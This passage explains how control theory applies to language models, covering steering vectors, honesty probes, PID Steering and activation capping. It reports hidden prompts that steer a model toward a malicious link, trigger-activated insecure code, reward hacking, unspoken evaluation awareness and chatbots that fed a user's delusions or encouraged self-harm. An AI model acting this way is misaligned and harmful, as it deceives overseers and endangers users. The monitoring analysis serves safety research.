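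Full controllability through the prompt is a poor goal, because a developer wants users to reach every useful answer but no dangerous one. The developer also wants to reserve a wider set of inputs for itself, and keeping activations private helps with this. Mishra and colleagues warn that a successful activation attack does not prove that a prompt could do the same. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, anyone who downloads them has the developer's inputs as well as the user's.

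Sampling cannot show that a dangerous answer is unreachable. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting answers into only two bins, safe and unsafe, to reduce the number of samples needed. By their formula, about 37,000 conversations without an unsafe answer would show with 95 per cent confidence that such answers occur less than once in 10,000 conversations of that type. But an attacker does not draw prompts from the sampled distribution. The optimiser that Bhargava and colleagues used found prompts that random sampling would almost never have produced.

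## What observability means for a trained model

A controller meant to keep a model out of dangerous states needs a way to tell which state the model is in. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations, inputs and measured outputs can work out its state. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese call a starting state unobservable if, whatever the inputs, it gives exactly the same outputs as a start at 0. A single nonzero state of this kind makes the whole system unobservable.

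### The rank test and a hidden component

In a linear system the inputs make no difference to the question, because anyone who knows them can subtract their effect from the readings. What remains is

y(0) = Cx(0), y(1) = CAx(0), …, y(n−1) = CAⁿ⁻¹x(0)

The test stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ in one matrix, and the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n. Readings after the first n add no information, again because of the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. Controllability and observability are "dual", meaning that replacing A and B with the transposes of A and C turns Kalman's controllability test into this one.

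Take the earlier matrix A = [[0.9, 0.3], [0, 1.1]] and suppose that the instruments measure only x₁, so C = (1, 0). Then CA = (0.9, 0.3), the rank is 2, and two readings reveal the variable that nobody measured:

x₂(0) = (y(1) − 0.9y(0)) / 0.3

For instance, readings of 1 and 1.2 mean that x₂ started at 1. A sensor on x₂ alone could not recover x₁. It gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1.1), which have rank 1 because x₁ never influences x₂.

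If we remove the coupling, so that A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 1.1]], and again measure x₁, the observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0) and rank 1. If the system starts at (1, 1) and receives no input, the reading falls from 1 to 0.005 in 50 steps. The system appears to have settled, but x₂ has grown about 117-fold. Starting at (1, 0) or (1, 1000) would have given exactly the same readings, so neither a longer record nor a more precise sensor for x₁ would help determine x₂.

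Dahleh and colleagues give a second form of the test that explains the example. A system is unobservable exactly when A has an eigenvector v with Cv = 0. The state can then evolve by itself along v without affecting the readings. Here v = (0, 1), and the state grows by 10 per cent a step in that direction. If the growth factor had been 0.8, the hidden part would have died out and the operator could have ignored it. Engineers call a system detectable if all its unobservable parts die out.

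The rank test gives only a yes or a no, as it did for controllability. With a coupling of 0.003 the rank is again 2, but the formula for x₂ now divides by 0.003, so an error of 0.001 in the second reading becomes an error of 0.33 in x₂. The observability Gramian, CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + …, measures how strongly a starting state affects the readings. Multiplying it by the state on both sides gives the sum of the squared readings from that state. For a start at (0, 1), the sum over two readings is 0.09 with the stronger coupling and 0.000009 with the weaker one. Ordinary sensor noise would hide the weaker signal.

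Observability also depends on the timing of measurements. Dahleh and colleagues describe an instrument that samples an oscillating particle's position at regular intervals. If the samples are exactly half a period apart, the position only changes sign from one sample to the next, whatever the velocity, so no number of samples will reveal the velocity.

### A user who sees only the text

Whether a language model is observable depends on who is observing it. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who sees only the text. This is early work on GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023). The "feelings" of the title are sequences of internal states that never appear in the output. The paper raises the question of feelings partly in jest and does not claim that models are sentient.

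Liu and colleagues take the state to be the window of recent tokens, as in the work on chatbots by Soatto and Tabuada. If the user sees every token, the state is the text on the screen. A user who missed the beginning still knows the whole state once the model has written enough to fill the window. A plain transformer with nothing hidden is therefore observable. This result is nearly trivial, and it assumes that the user knows the function from tokens to activations, which requires the weights.

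Most companies begin a chat with instructions hidden from the user, and this hidden prompt changes the model's output. Suppose a user sends a prompt and receives some text. Any one of many hidden prompts could have been in place, and each would have led to its own sequence of internal states. The indistinguishable set contains all the sequences that would have produced exactly that text. The model is observable for that user prompt if the set never has more than one member, whatever text the user receives.

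Liu and colleagues tested four types of model. They took the most probable token at each step and followed the text for up to 100 tokens. In the first type, the hidden prompt is one ordinary token. In the second, it is the average of ten random tokens' vectors, which matches no token. The third has a hidden memory that the program overwrites at each step with a blend of the m highest-scoring candidates for the next token. The user does not know m. The table shows the size of the largest indistinguishable set as a share of all the internal sequences tested.

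| Hidden part of the model | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary token | 35% | 20% |
| A vector that matches no token | 70% | 15% |
| A memory of the previous step | 80% | 30% |

The fourth type mixes each new memory half and half with the old one, and it was not observable either.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because a random token in front of a sentence often has little influence on what follows, and a hidden prompt that never changes the text does the reader no harm. A delayed effect is more worrying, and Liu and colleagues produced one on LLaMA-2-7B. They asked the model whether large language models are dangerous, once with a harmless hidden prompt and once with a specially optimised one. Both answers began with the same sentence explaining what a language model is, so a reader could not yet have told them apart. The answer with the harmless prompt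 then listed uses, while the other told the reader to visit a link. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

Users can also choose prompts that make the differences easier to detect. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to make the answers under 1,000 different hidden tokens diverge as much as possible. The largest indistinguishable set shrank to about 1 per cent of the total, but never to a single member.

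They also prove that observability from text can fail even without a hidden prompt, if the model passes vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next. The theorem shows only that some of these models are unobservable, but models designed to reason in vectors lose the guarantee that a plain transformer has.

The provider wrote the hidden prompt, so it has none of these difficulties. Whether a model is observable depends on which measurements the observer has, just as reachability depended on which inputs someone may apply.

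### A developer who sees every activation

A developer who runs the model has its weights and can record every activation at every layer. In the linear model this means C = I, so the system passes the rank test for observability whatever A is. This result is as uninformative as the proof that a model is controllable when any vector may be added at any layer. The developer knows the state exactly, as thousands of numbers per token and layer, but lacks a function that uses those numbers to answer a question such as "Is this statement honest?"

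Control theory addresses a similar problem. Engineers often need only some quantity z = Fx, where F is a matrix with few rows, rather than the whole state x. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) calls a system functionally observable if the readings determine z. This holds exactly when every row of F is a linear combination of the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on. In the hidden-component example, F = (1, 0), which selects x₁, meets this condition, but F = (0, 1), which selects x₂, does not.

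A system can satisfy this condition without being observable as a whole. One of their examples is a network of ten variables with two sensors. Its observability matrix has rank 9, so part of the state stays hidden, but an estimator that tracks only two variables can recover the target. They use the same method to estimate how many people are infected in areas with little testing, using data from areas with plenty of testing.

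In all these cases, someone has specified F. The infected share of a district is a variable in the epidemic model, so its row of F has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No one can write down the corresponding row for honesty. When C = I, every F satisfies the condition, even one filled with random numbers, so the theory can't distinguish a valid readout from an invalid one.

A missing readout therefore needs a different remedy from a lack of observability in Kalman's sense. An engineer with an unobservable state can add or move a sensor or change the sampling times, but more sensors don't help a developer who already records everything and needs evidence of what the recordings mean. For the same reason, a proof that a model is observable does not show whether anyone could catch it deceiving them.

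Some properties, such as whether a model's statement is true, can't be determined from its activations alone because they also depend on the world. Two copies of a model in identical states could name the same person as mayor, one on the day before an election and one on the day after, and only the first might be right. Honesty is a better candidate for observability because it depends on whether what a model states matches what it represents as true, and both are part of the system. This assumes that the model represents some answer as true, which it may not do for every question.

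### Probes, trait directions and other candidates

The most common candidates for the missing F are linear. To build a linear probe for honesty, researchers collect honest and dishonest statements, record the activations x at one layer, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the honest statements and negative for the dishonest ones. Neuronpedia, an online platform for research on model internals, lists honesty, harmlessness, space and time coordinates, and game states among the things researchers have found with probes. A trait direction is the difference-of-means vector from activation steering, used to measure activations instead of changing them. Its score is the feature strength that steering methods already use.

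The two methods can give different directions. Suppose honesty shifts an activation by (1, 0), formality shifts it by (1, 1), and the honest and dishonest training texts are equally formal on average. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), and its score rises by 1 when a text is honest but also when a text is formal. A probe trained on the same texts can learn w = (1, −1), whose score rises by 1 with honesty and does not change with formality.

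The first direction is better for steering. Steering with (1, −1) adds two units of honesty and removes one of formality, so the text would also become less formal. A good readout and a good steering vector can be different directions, just as C and B are different matrices in the linear model. Changing a model's behaviour with a direction therefore doesn't prove that the direction measures that behaviour well.

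Some newer readouts don't require labelled examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single matrix per layer, so it is a C in the strict sense. An earlier version, the Jacobian lens, averaged the model's Jacobians over many token positions to show which concepts an activation represents, but some positions contributed mostly noise and spoiled the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns weights that in practice discard the worst clusters. It was better at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe their findings as preliminary.

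A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it uses two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain most of the information in the activation. But it need not mean what a human reader takes it to mean, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so evidence that they are faithful has to come from elsewhere.

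### How researchers test a readout

Like a steering vector, a probe can pick up incidental differences between its two sets of training texts, such as length. Researchers therefore test it on topics absent from the training set and on texts that reverse the suspected correlation, such as short lies and long truths if the training lies were longer. They can also compare it with a classifier that uses only the text, to check whether the activations improve accuracy.

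Every such test needs some cases where people already know the right answer. These are comparatively easy to find for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, because people can often check afterwards whether a program really solves the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

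Honesty is harder to label. The simplest way to collect dishonest statements is to instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction or the role-playing, and miss lies told without instruction. One way to avoid this problem is to deliberately give a model a fault and test whether investigators who don't know the fault can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test using AI agents as investigators. Agents did better when they could use the written descriptions of activations, and could then succeed without access to the data that had created the fault.

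They also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported this reading. Agreement between methods is good evidence when they have different weaknesses, but weaker evidence if both respond to the same irrelevant feature of the text.

A probe's accuracy on a balanced test set can also be a poor guide to how well it will work in use. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of dishonest answers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, then in a million answers the probe will catch 99 of the 100 dishonest ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A human reviewer could use such a probe to narrow down what to read, but an automatic controller that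 acted on every alarm would mostly be correcting honest answers.

Errors that are all in the same direction affect a controller as a biased sensor does. Activation capping, which limits how far a trait score can go, depends on the readout as a controller depends on its sensor.

### Behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger

All of these tests use recordings, and a recording contains only the behaviour that the inputs brought out. Take the e-mail server with the fitted model y(k+1) = 0.43y(k) + 0.47u(k). If the administrator raised the limit by 10 long before an engineer started recording, the engineer sees a steady 8.2 extra requests. A more sluggish server, with y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.0825u(k), would settle at almost the same level. While the limit stays fixed, the engineer cannot tell the two servers apart, however long the recording. If the limit is raised by another 10, the first server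 gains 4.7 requests in one step and the second only 0.8.

Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal a system's dynamics. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) defines this formally using a matrix with K rows. The first row is the input sequence, and each later row is the one above it shifted by one step, with incomplete columns dropped. The input is persistently exciting of order K if no row is a linear combination of the others. For K = 2, the constant input 1, 1, 1, 1 fails because its two rows are identical, while the input 1, 0, 0, 1 passes because its rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are not multiples of each other.

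Willems' fundamental lemma shows how much variety in the input is enough. For a controllable linear system with n state variables and one input, a single recorded run determines every possible run of length L if the input is persistently exciting of order L + n. With two state variables and runs of ten steps, the required order is 12, which takes at least 23 samples. If the order is below L, the data are always insufficient, and between L and L + n they are insufficient for some starting states. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (2025) shows that an input that works for every controllable system must be persistently exciting of order L + n. The engineer can design the input without knowing the system's equations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes how engineers then design controllers directly from such data.

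The lemma relies on linearity, so it doesn't guarantee that varied test prompts will reveal everything about a language model. In a linear system, the response to an unusual input is a sum of responses to ordinary ones. A language model, however, might write secure code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a weakness. Its answers to prompts without the phrase are compatible with any behaviour on prompts that contain it.

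Random testing will probably miss the trigger phrase, just as it can miss a dangerous answer that only a rare prompt produces. Designed inputs do better, as Liu and colleagues' optimised prompt did. But Liu and colleagues knew the 1,000 hidden tokens that their prompt had to tell apart, and someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such list.

The difficulty remains even with access to the activations, because probes are also trained on recordings. Suppose an activation has three entries and the third is 0 in every training example. The data then don't constrain the probe's third weight. If the trigger raises this entry to 5, even a probe that has passed every earlier test will give the same score as before if its third weight is 0, or an arbitrary score if that weight is arbitrary.

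Unlike the user, the developer can search the weights, which contain whatever produces the triggered behaviour even when no input triggers it. The search doesn't depend on finding the trigger, but it does require some idea of what to look for. Experiments with planted faults are encouraging, but researchers choose which faults to plant, and a fault that arises by accident in training may look quite different.

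### How reliable internal monitors are in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team reported a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In control terms, both teams now put less effort into a complete account of the system and more into readouts useful for particular purposes.

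One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This is compatible with the theorem that a plain transformer is observable from its text. The text and the weights together determine every activation, including those involved in unwritten reasoning. But a person reading the text doesn't compute the activations, and would need a valid readout to interpret them. As models do more of their work without writing it down, monitoring depends more on such readouts.

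According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Readouts can also degrade when developers train a model against them, or when the model can influence what it reveals.

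## Feedback controllers acting on a model's layers

Internal monitors may be too unreliable to serve as the main defence, but researchers already use simple ones to steer models automatically. These monitors usually measure the strength of a feature along one direction in the model's activations. A controller also needs a rule that turns the measured error into a correction, and most engineers would start with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control.

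### Proportional, integral and derivative action

Take a state that a constant disturbance pushes up by 0.5 at every step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + 0.5

The setpoint is 0, so the error is e(k) = −x(k). A proportional controller with a gain of 0.5 applies u(k) = 0.5e(k), which turns the system into x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and settles at 1, where the correction of −0.5 cancels the disturbance. This leaves a permanent offset of 1. The offset equals 0.5 divided by the gain, so a higher gain reduces it. But the state no longer settles once the gain reaches 2, so proportional control alone can't reduce the offset to 0.25 or less.

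An integral term removes the remaining error. The controller keeps a running sum of earlier errors and adds a multiple of that sum to its correction. The sum keeps changing as long as there is any error, so the state can settle only at 0. With an integral gain of 0.1, the state rises to 0.83 at the third step, falls to 0.12 by the tenth, dips slightly below 0 and then settles at 0. By then the sum has reached −5, and the integral term, which is a tenth of the sum, supplies the whole correction of −0.5.

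A larger integral gain works faster but overshoots. With a gain of 0.4 the state passes 0 by the fifth step, but the sum is still large and takes time to unwind, so the state swings down to −0.59. The derivative term responds to the latest change in the error and so opposes fast movement in either direction. With a derivative gain of 0.4, the state swings down only to −0.36. The full rule, with gains P, I and D, is

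u(k) = P e(k) + I [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + D [e(k) − e(k−1)]

### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule to a transformer by using k as the layer index. At each layer, the setpoint is the average activation on texts with the desired property, and the measured output is the average on texts without it. The error is therefore the difference of means, the vector that activation steering already uses.

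Seen this way, adding a multiple of the difference of means at each layer is proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues fit three older methods into this scheme: activation addition (the basic method of adding the vector), directional ablation and Mean-AcT (mean activation transport). Mean-AcT also adds the vector, but can work through the layers in order, steering the activations for the undesired texts at one layer before measuring the difference at the next. Each vector then has to correct only the difference that remains after the earlier ones.

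PID Steering adds integral and derivative terms to proportional control. Suppose the differences at three successive layers are 2, 1.5 and 1.2 along one direction, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is then 1.2 + 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.05 × (−0.3) = 1.535, about 28 per cent more than proportional control alone would apply.

Their theorem on residual error starts from a linear approximation of how the average error passes through a layer:

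e(k+1) = A(k)[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

Steering reduces the error by u(k), and the layer multiplies the remaining error by its average Jacobian A(k). The disturbance w(k) arises mainly because texts differ while the steering vector is the same for all of them. Suppose that a mildly toxic text has an error of 1 and a severely toxic one an error of 3, and that the layer multiplies the mild text's error by 1 and the severe text's by 2. The controller reduces both errors by their average, 2, which leaves −1 for the mild text (an overshoot) and 1 for the severe one. The layer turns these into −1 and 2. Their average is 0.5, whereas multiplying the average error after steering, 0, by the average Jacobian gives 0, and the difference of 0.5 is the disturbance.

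If A and w settle to constant values, proportional control leaves a permanent error. In the one-dimensional case, this error is w / (1 − (1 − P)A). In the example A is 1.5 on average, so a gain of 0.5 would leave an error of 2 and a gain of 1 would leave 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an integral term cancels the "matched" part of the disturbance, the part in directions the layer's Jacobian can produce. The remaining error comes from the unmatched part and from changes in A and w between layers.

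These results concern the average error, and the theorem gives no guarantee for individual texts. In the two-text example, adding 2.33 instead of 2 brings the average error after the layer to 0, as an integral term would eventually do, but the mild text overshoots by 1.33 and the severe one falls short by 1.33. A developer who wants to prevent severely toxic answers would care about that shortfall.

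The published proof for the integral term also has a gap. It bounds the error with the matrix [[q, Mh], [1, 1]], where h is the integral gain, M limits the size of the layers' Jacobians and q limits the growth of the error under proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the error stays bounded if q + Mh is below 1, but their derivation contains a sign error. The matrix's larger eigenvalue is above 1 for every positive h, so the bound grows with each layer. Their condition is correct for simple cases such as the worked example, where it requires h to be below 0.5. It may hold more widely, but this proof doesn't establish that.

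The experiments don't depend on the proof. Nguyen and colleagues had two small models continue 1,000 prompts from a dataset that tends to draw out toxic text. A classifier and another language model then rated the continuations. The table shows the percentage rated toxic, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
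| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Activation addition | 3.96 | 13.43 | 5.57 | 15.73 |
| Mean-AcT, layers treated separately | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Mean-AcT, layers in order | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| PID Steering, layers in order | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

PID Steering reduced toxicity the most on both models. Nguyen and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly eightfold, which is right for the classifier, but by the judge's ratings it was 4.6-fold for Gemma and 3.4-fold for Llama. Proportional control alone achieved most of the reduction. On both models and both measures, treating the layers in order helped more than adding the integral and derivative terms. By the classifier, those terms lowered toxicity by a further 0.17 and 0.49 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs.

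A separate test on Gemma gives better evidence that the integral term matters. Toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. General ability declined modestly. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent for Llama, and both models became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

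Activation addition is also proportional control in this scheme, and it had almost no effect, so the label is of little use in predicting how well a method will work.

### Feedback while tuning, but not in use

PID Steering computes its errors from two datasets that are fixed before anyone uses the model, so it adds the same vectors for every later text. Skifstad and colleagues therefore describe the method as "effectively yielding an open-loop solution". If a user's text has a feature strength 2 units below that of the training texts, the added vectors don't change. In a model whose layers pass that difference on unchanged, the feature would still be 2 units too low after the last layer.

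The tuning involves some feedback. When Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers in order, the vector for layer 10 depends on how steering at layers 1 to 9 changed the model's activations on the training texts. Similarly, an engineer could measure a building's temperature for a test week, correct the heating timetable until the rooms stay warm, and then run that timetable all winter. The timetable may work very well, but it won't adjust the heating when someone opens a window.

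The exception is PID Steering combined with directional ablation, where PID Steering fixes only the direction and the amount subtracted still depends on the current activation.

The term "steady state" poses a different problem because it describes what happens after many steps. In the worked example, the integral term with a gain of 0.1 has hardly helped by the third step, when the state is 0.83 instead of 0.88. After eight steps the state is still 0.30. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has finitely many layers and that nobody knows which layer the error will settle at. They suggest gains that act fast, with a derivative term to limit the overshoot.

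Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the theorem by plotting how much of the initial error remains at each depth. Under proportional control, the error levels off above 0. The integral term removes this offset but overshoots, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot. One of the two models in these plots is a 150-layer network with random weights, nearly twice as deep as the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Because it is untrained, it has no toxic behaviour to correct. Its plot shows that the equations can describe a deep stack of transformer layers, but not that trained models have enough layers for the error to reach a steady state. The other model is the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for which they plot only about 70 measuring points.

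Summing errors over layers also assumes that the errors measure the same thing at every layer. A thermostat can add yesterday's error to today's because both are temperature differences. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the differences of means at any two layers had a positive cosine similarity, but this only means that the angle between them was below 90 degrees. The size of activations also varies between layers, so Skifstad and colleagues scale their setpoints separately at each layer.

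### Activation capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that does measure the current run. Developers train a chat model to write as one particular character, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that shows how far a model has moved from this character, and then limited that movement.

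To find the Assistant Axis, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. They had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model checked whether the answers were in character. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that passed, and they did the same for a separate set of answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the average for normal behaviour minus the average over the roles. It is another difference of means, and it closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most from one another.

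The capping rule changes the activation h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the feature strength of h along it, and τ is a threshold. If the strength is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the strength is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, so "capping" here means setting a lower limit.

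In the earlier example with v = (0.6, −0.8), a threshold of 0.8 has the same effect on the activation (2, 3) as the setpoint of 0.8 did. The two methods differ at the benign average, (4, 0), which has a strength of 2.4. Capping leaves it unchanged, whereas a controller that held the strength at 0.8 would subtract 1.6v, even though the answer was already good.

Below the threshold, capping is proportional control with a gain of 1, and above it the controller does nothing. The controller has no integral term, so it doesn't correct for changes in feature strength made by layers after the last capped one.

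Lu and colleagues chose the threshold from the distribution of feature strengths over 912,000 answers, some from the normal assistant and some from other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was also close to the assistant's average. A floor at that average would probably act on about half of the assistant's ordinary answers, though usually only slightly. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes capping as a light touch that intervenes only outside the normal range.

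They mapped the axis in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and report capping results for Qwen and Llama. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Each cap measures the activation again, so it can correct changes made since the previous cap.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that asked for something harmful while telling the model to play a character who would comply. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 per cent of these prompts. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, though Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50. Even with the larger reduction, a quarter to a third of these attacks would still work. Scores did not fall on four tests of ability, which covered instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics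 and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

### Persona drift

Capping is also meant for conversations in which nobody is attacking the model. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

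In one case, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. In another case, Qwen offered itself as the sole companion of a user who was withdrawing from other people. Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. With capping, Qwen responded to the first user with appropriate caution and encouraged the second to seek contact with other people. Llama, also with capping, recognised the signs of serious distress.

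Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message, not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The word "drift" therefore seems mostly misleading, because it suggests an error that builds up. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an insider-trading broker, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant end. It then refused half the time when asked about obtaining a fake passport, after consistently answering the earlier unethical requests.

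A better comparison is a car on hilly ground, where each message is a new slope. Feedback is useful there too, because the slopes can't be known in advance. But the conversation can also form a loop, since a user who gets encouragement may write a more extreme message next. The capping experiments leave this loop out because Lu and colleagues replayed the original user messages word for word. The simulated user therefore kept escalating even after the capped model had given a more careful answer. They found that the replay didn't badly disrupt the conversations, but a real user might have calmed down sooner or pushed harder.

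The axis also measures distance from the assistant character rather than harm. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Capping will therefore suppress some harmless role-play, and it won't catch harmful answers that a model gives while still sounding like the assistant. None of the models was among the most capable even when the study appeared, and none reasoned before answering.

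### A test for real feedback

A steering method uses feedback if its correction depends on what happens in the current run. A fixed steering vector does not use feedback, and neither does PID Steering when it adds its precomputed vectors, however carefully Nguyen and colleagues tuned them. Capping does, because the amount it adds depends on the feature strength at that layer, for that token, in that run. Skifstad and colleagues' A-LQR also uses feedback, since it scales each correction by the error it measures.

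Feedback seems to help mainly by avoiding unnecessary changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with a fixed vector to two rules that first measure each token's feature strength. Both rules leave a token alone if its strength is above a threshold. If the strength is below the threshold, one rule moves it to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the threshold.

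For example, with a threshold of 0 and a target of 1.5, a token at −1 moves to 1.5 under the target rule and to 1 under the mirror rule. A token at −0.1 also moves to 1.5 under the target rule, but only to 0.1 under the mirror rule. Both rules leave a token at 0.5 where it is. A fixed vector of strength 2 would move the three tokens to 1, 1.9 and 2.5, so the token that needed no correction would end up furthest above the threshold.

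Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to counteract those instructions. All three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. On Llama, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100, depending on the method. The methods differed more in their side effects. The fixed vector reduced general ability the most and made the model repeat itself far more in longer conversations. The mirror rule preserved ability best. The target rule came close, reducing ability only when it was used to make Llama more honest.

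A feedback controller can also measure something other than an activation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies feedback to models that control robots. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task because the value didn't adapt as the surroundings changed. The closed-loop version calculates an error at every time step, such as the gap between the current height and a target of twice the initial height, and adjusts the neurons accordingly.

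Feedback can also work by selection. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes an art installation that generates text following a planned rise and fall of wind force. At each step, the program generates several continuations with different steering settings, scores each with a probe, and keeps the one closest to the planned force. The paper's static method instead uses whichever setting came closest in an earlier trial. Selection counts as feedback because the choice depends on what the model has just written, even though each steering setting is fixed.

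Engineers can test whether a steering method uses feedback by processing the same text twice, adding a small known push to the activation at layer 10 the second time, and recording every later correction. If the corrections are identical, the method is open loop. If they differ, the engineers should check whether they oppose the push, since feedback with the wrong sign or too high a gain would make the error worse. They should also repeat both runs without the controller, because the later layers may shrink the push by themselves.

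Capping would respond to a push only if it lowered the feature strength below the threshold. An activation could therefore move a long way at right angles to the axis without triggering a correction, unless later layers turned that movement into a change along the axis.

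## Optimal control using a linear approximation of the model

Activation capping corrects one layer at a time without accounting for how later layers will affect the correction. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a similar rule with both a lower and an upper limit, and calls coordinating the corrections across all layers the natural next step. Skifstad and colleagues had already done this in April 2026 with A-LQR, which adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical control method, to transformers.

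### The linear quadratic regulator

LQR finds the inputs that bring a linear system close to its target without too much effort. If x is the deviation from the target, the cost over N steps is the sum of

x(k)ᵀQx(k) + u(k)ᵀRu(k)

for k from 0 to N−1, plus x(N)ᵀSx(N) at the end. The designer chooses the three matrices. Q sets the price of errors along the way, R the price of inputs, and S the price of the error that remains at the end. Because the cost uses squares, one input of 2 costs twice as much as two inputs of 1.

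The calculation runs backwards. Let x(k)ᵀP(k)x(k) be the lowest cost still to come from state x(k). At the end there are no choices left, so P(N) = S. At each earlier step, the best input minimises its own price plus the lowest cost from wherever it leads. This gives

K(k) = (R + BᵀP(k+1)B)⁻¹BᵀP(k+1)A

P(k) = Q + AᵀP(k+1)A − AᵀP(k+1)BK(k)

and the best input is u(k) = −K(k)x(k), where K(k) is called the gain. The gains depend on the model and the prices but not on the state, so engineers can compute them before the system runs. The inputs themselves still respond to the measured state.

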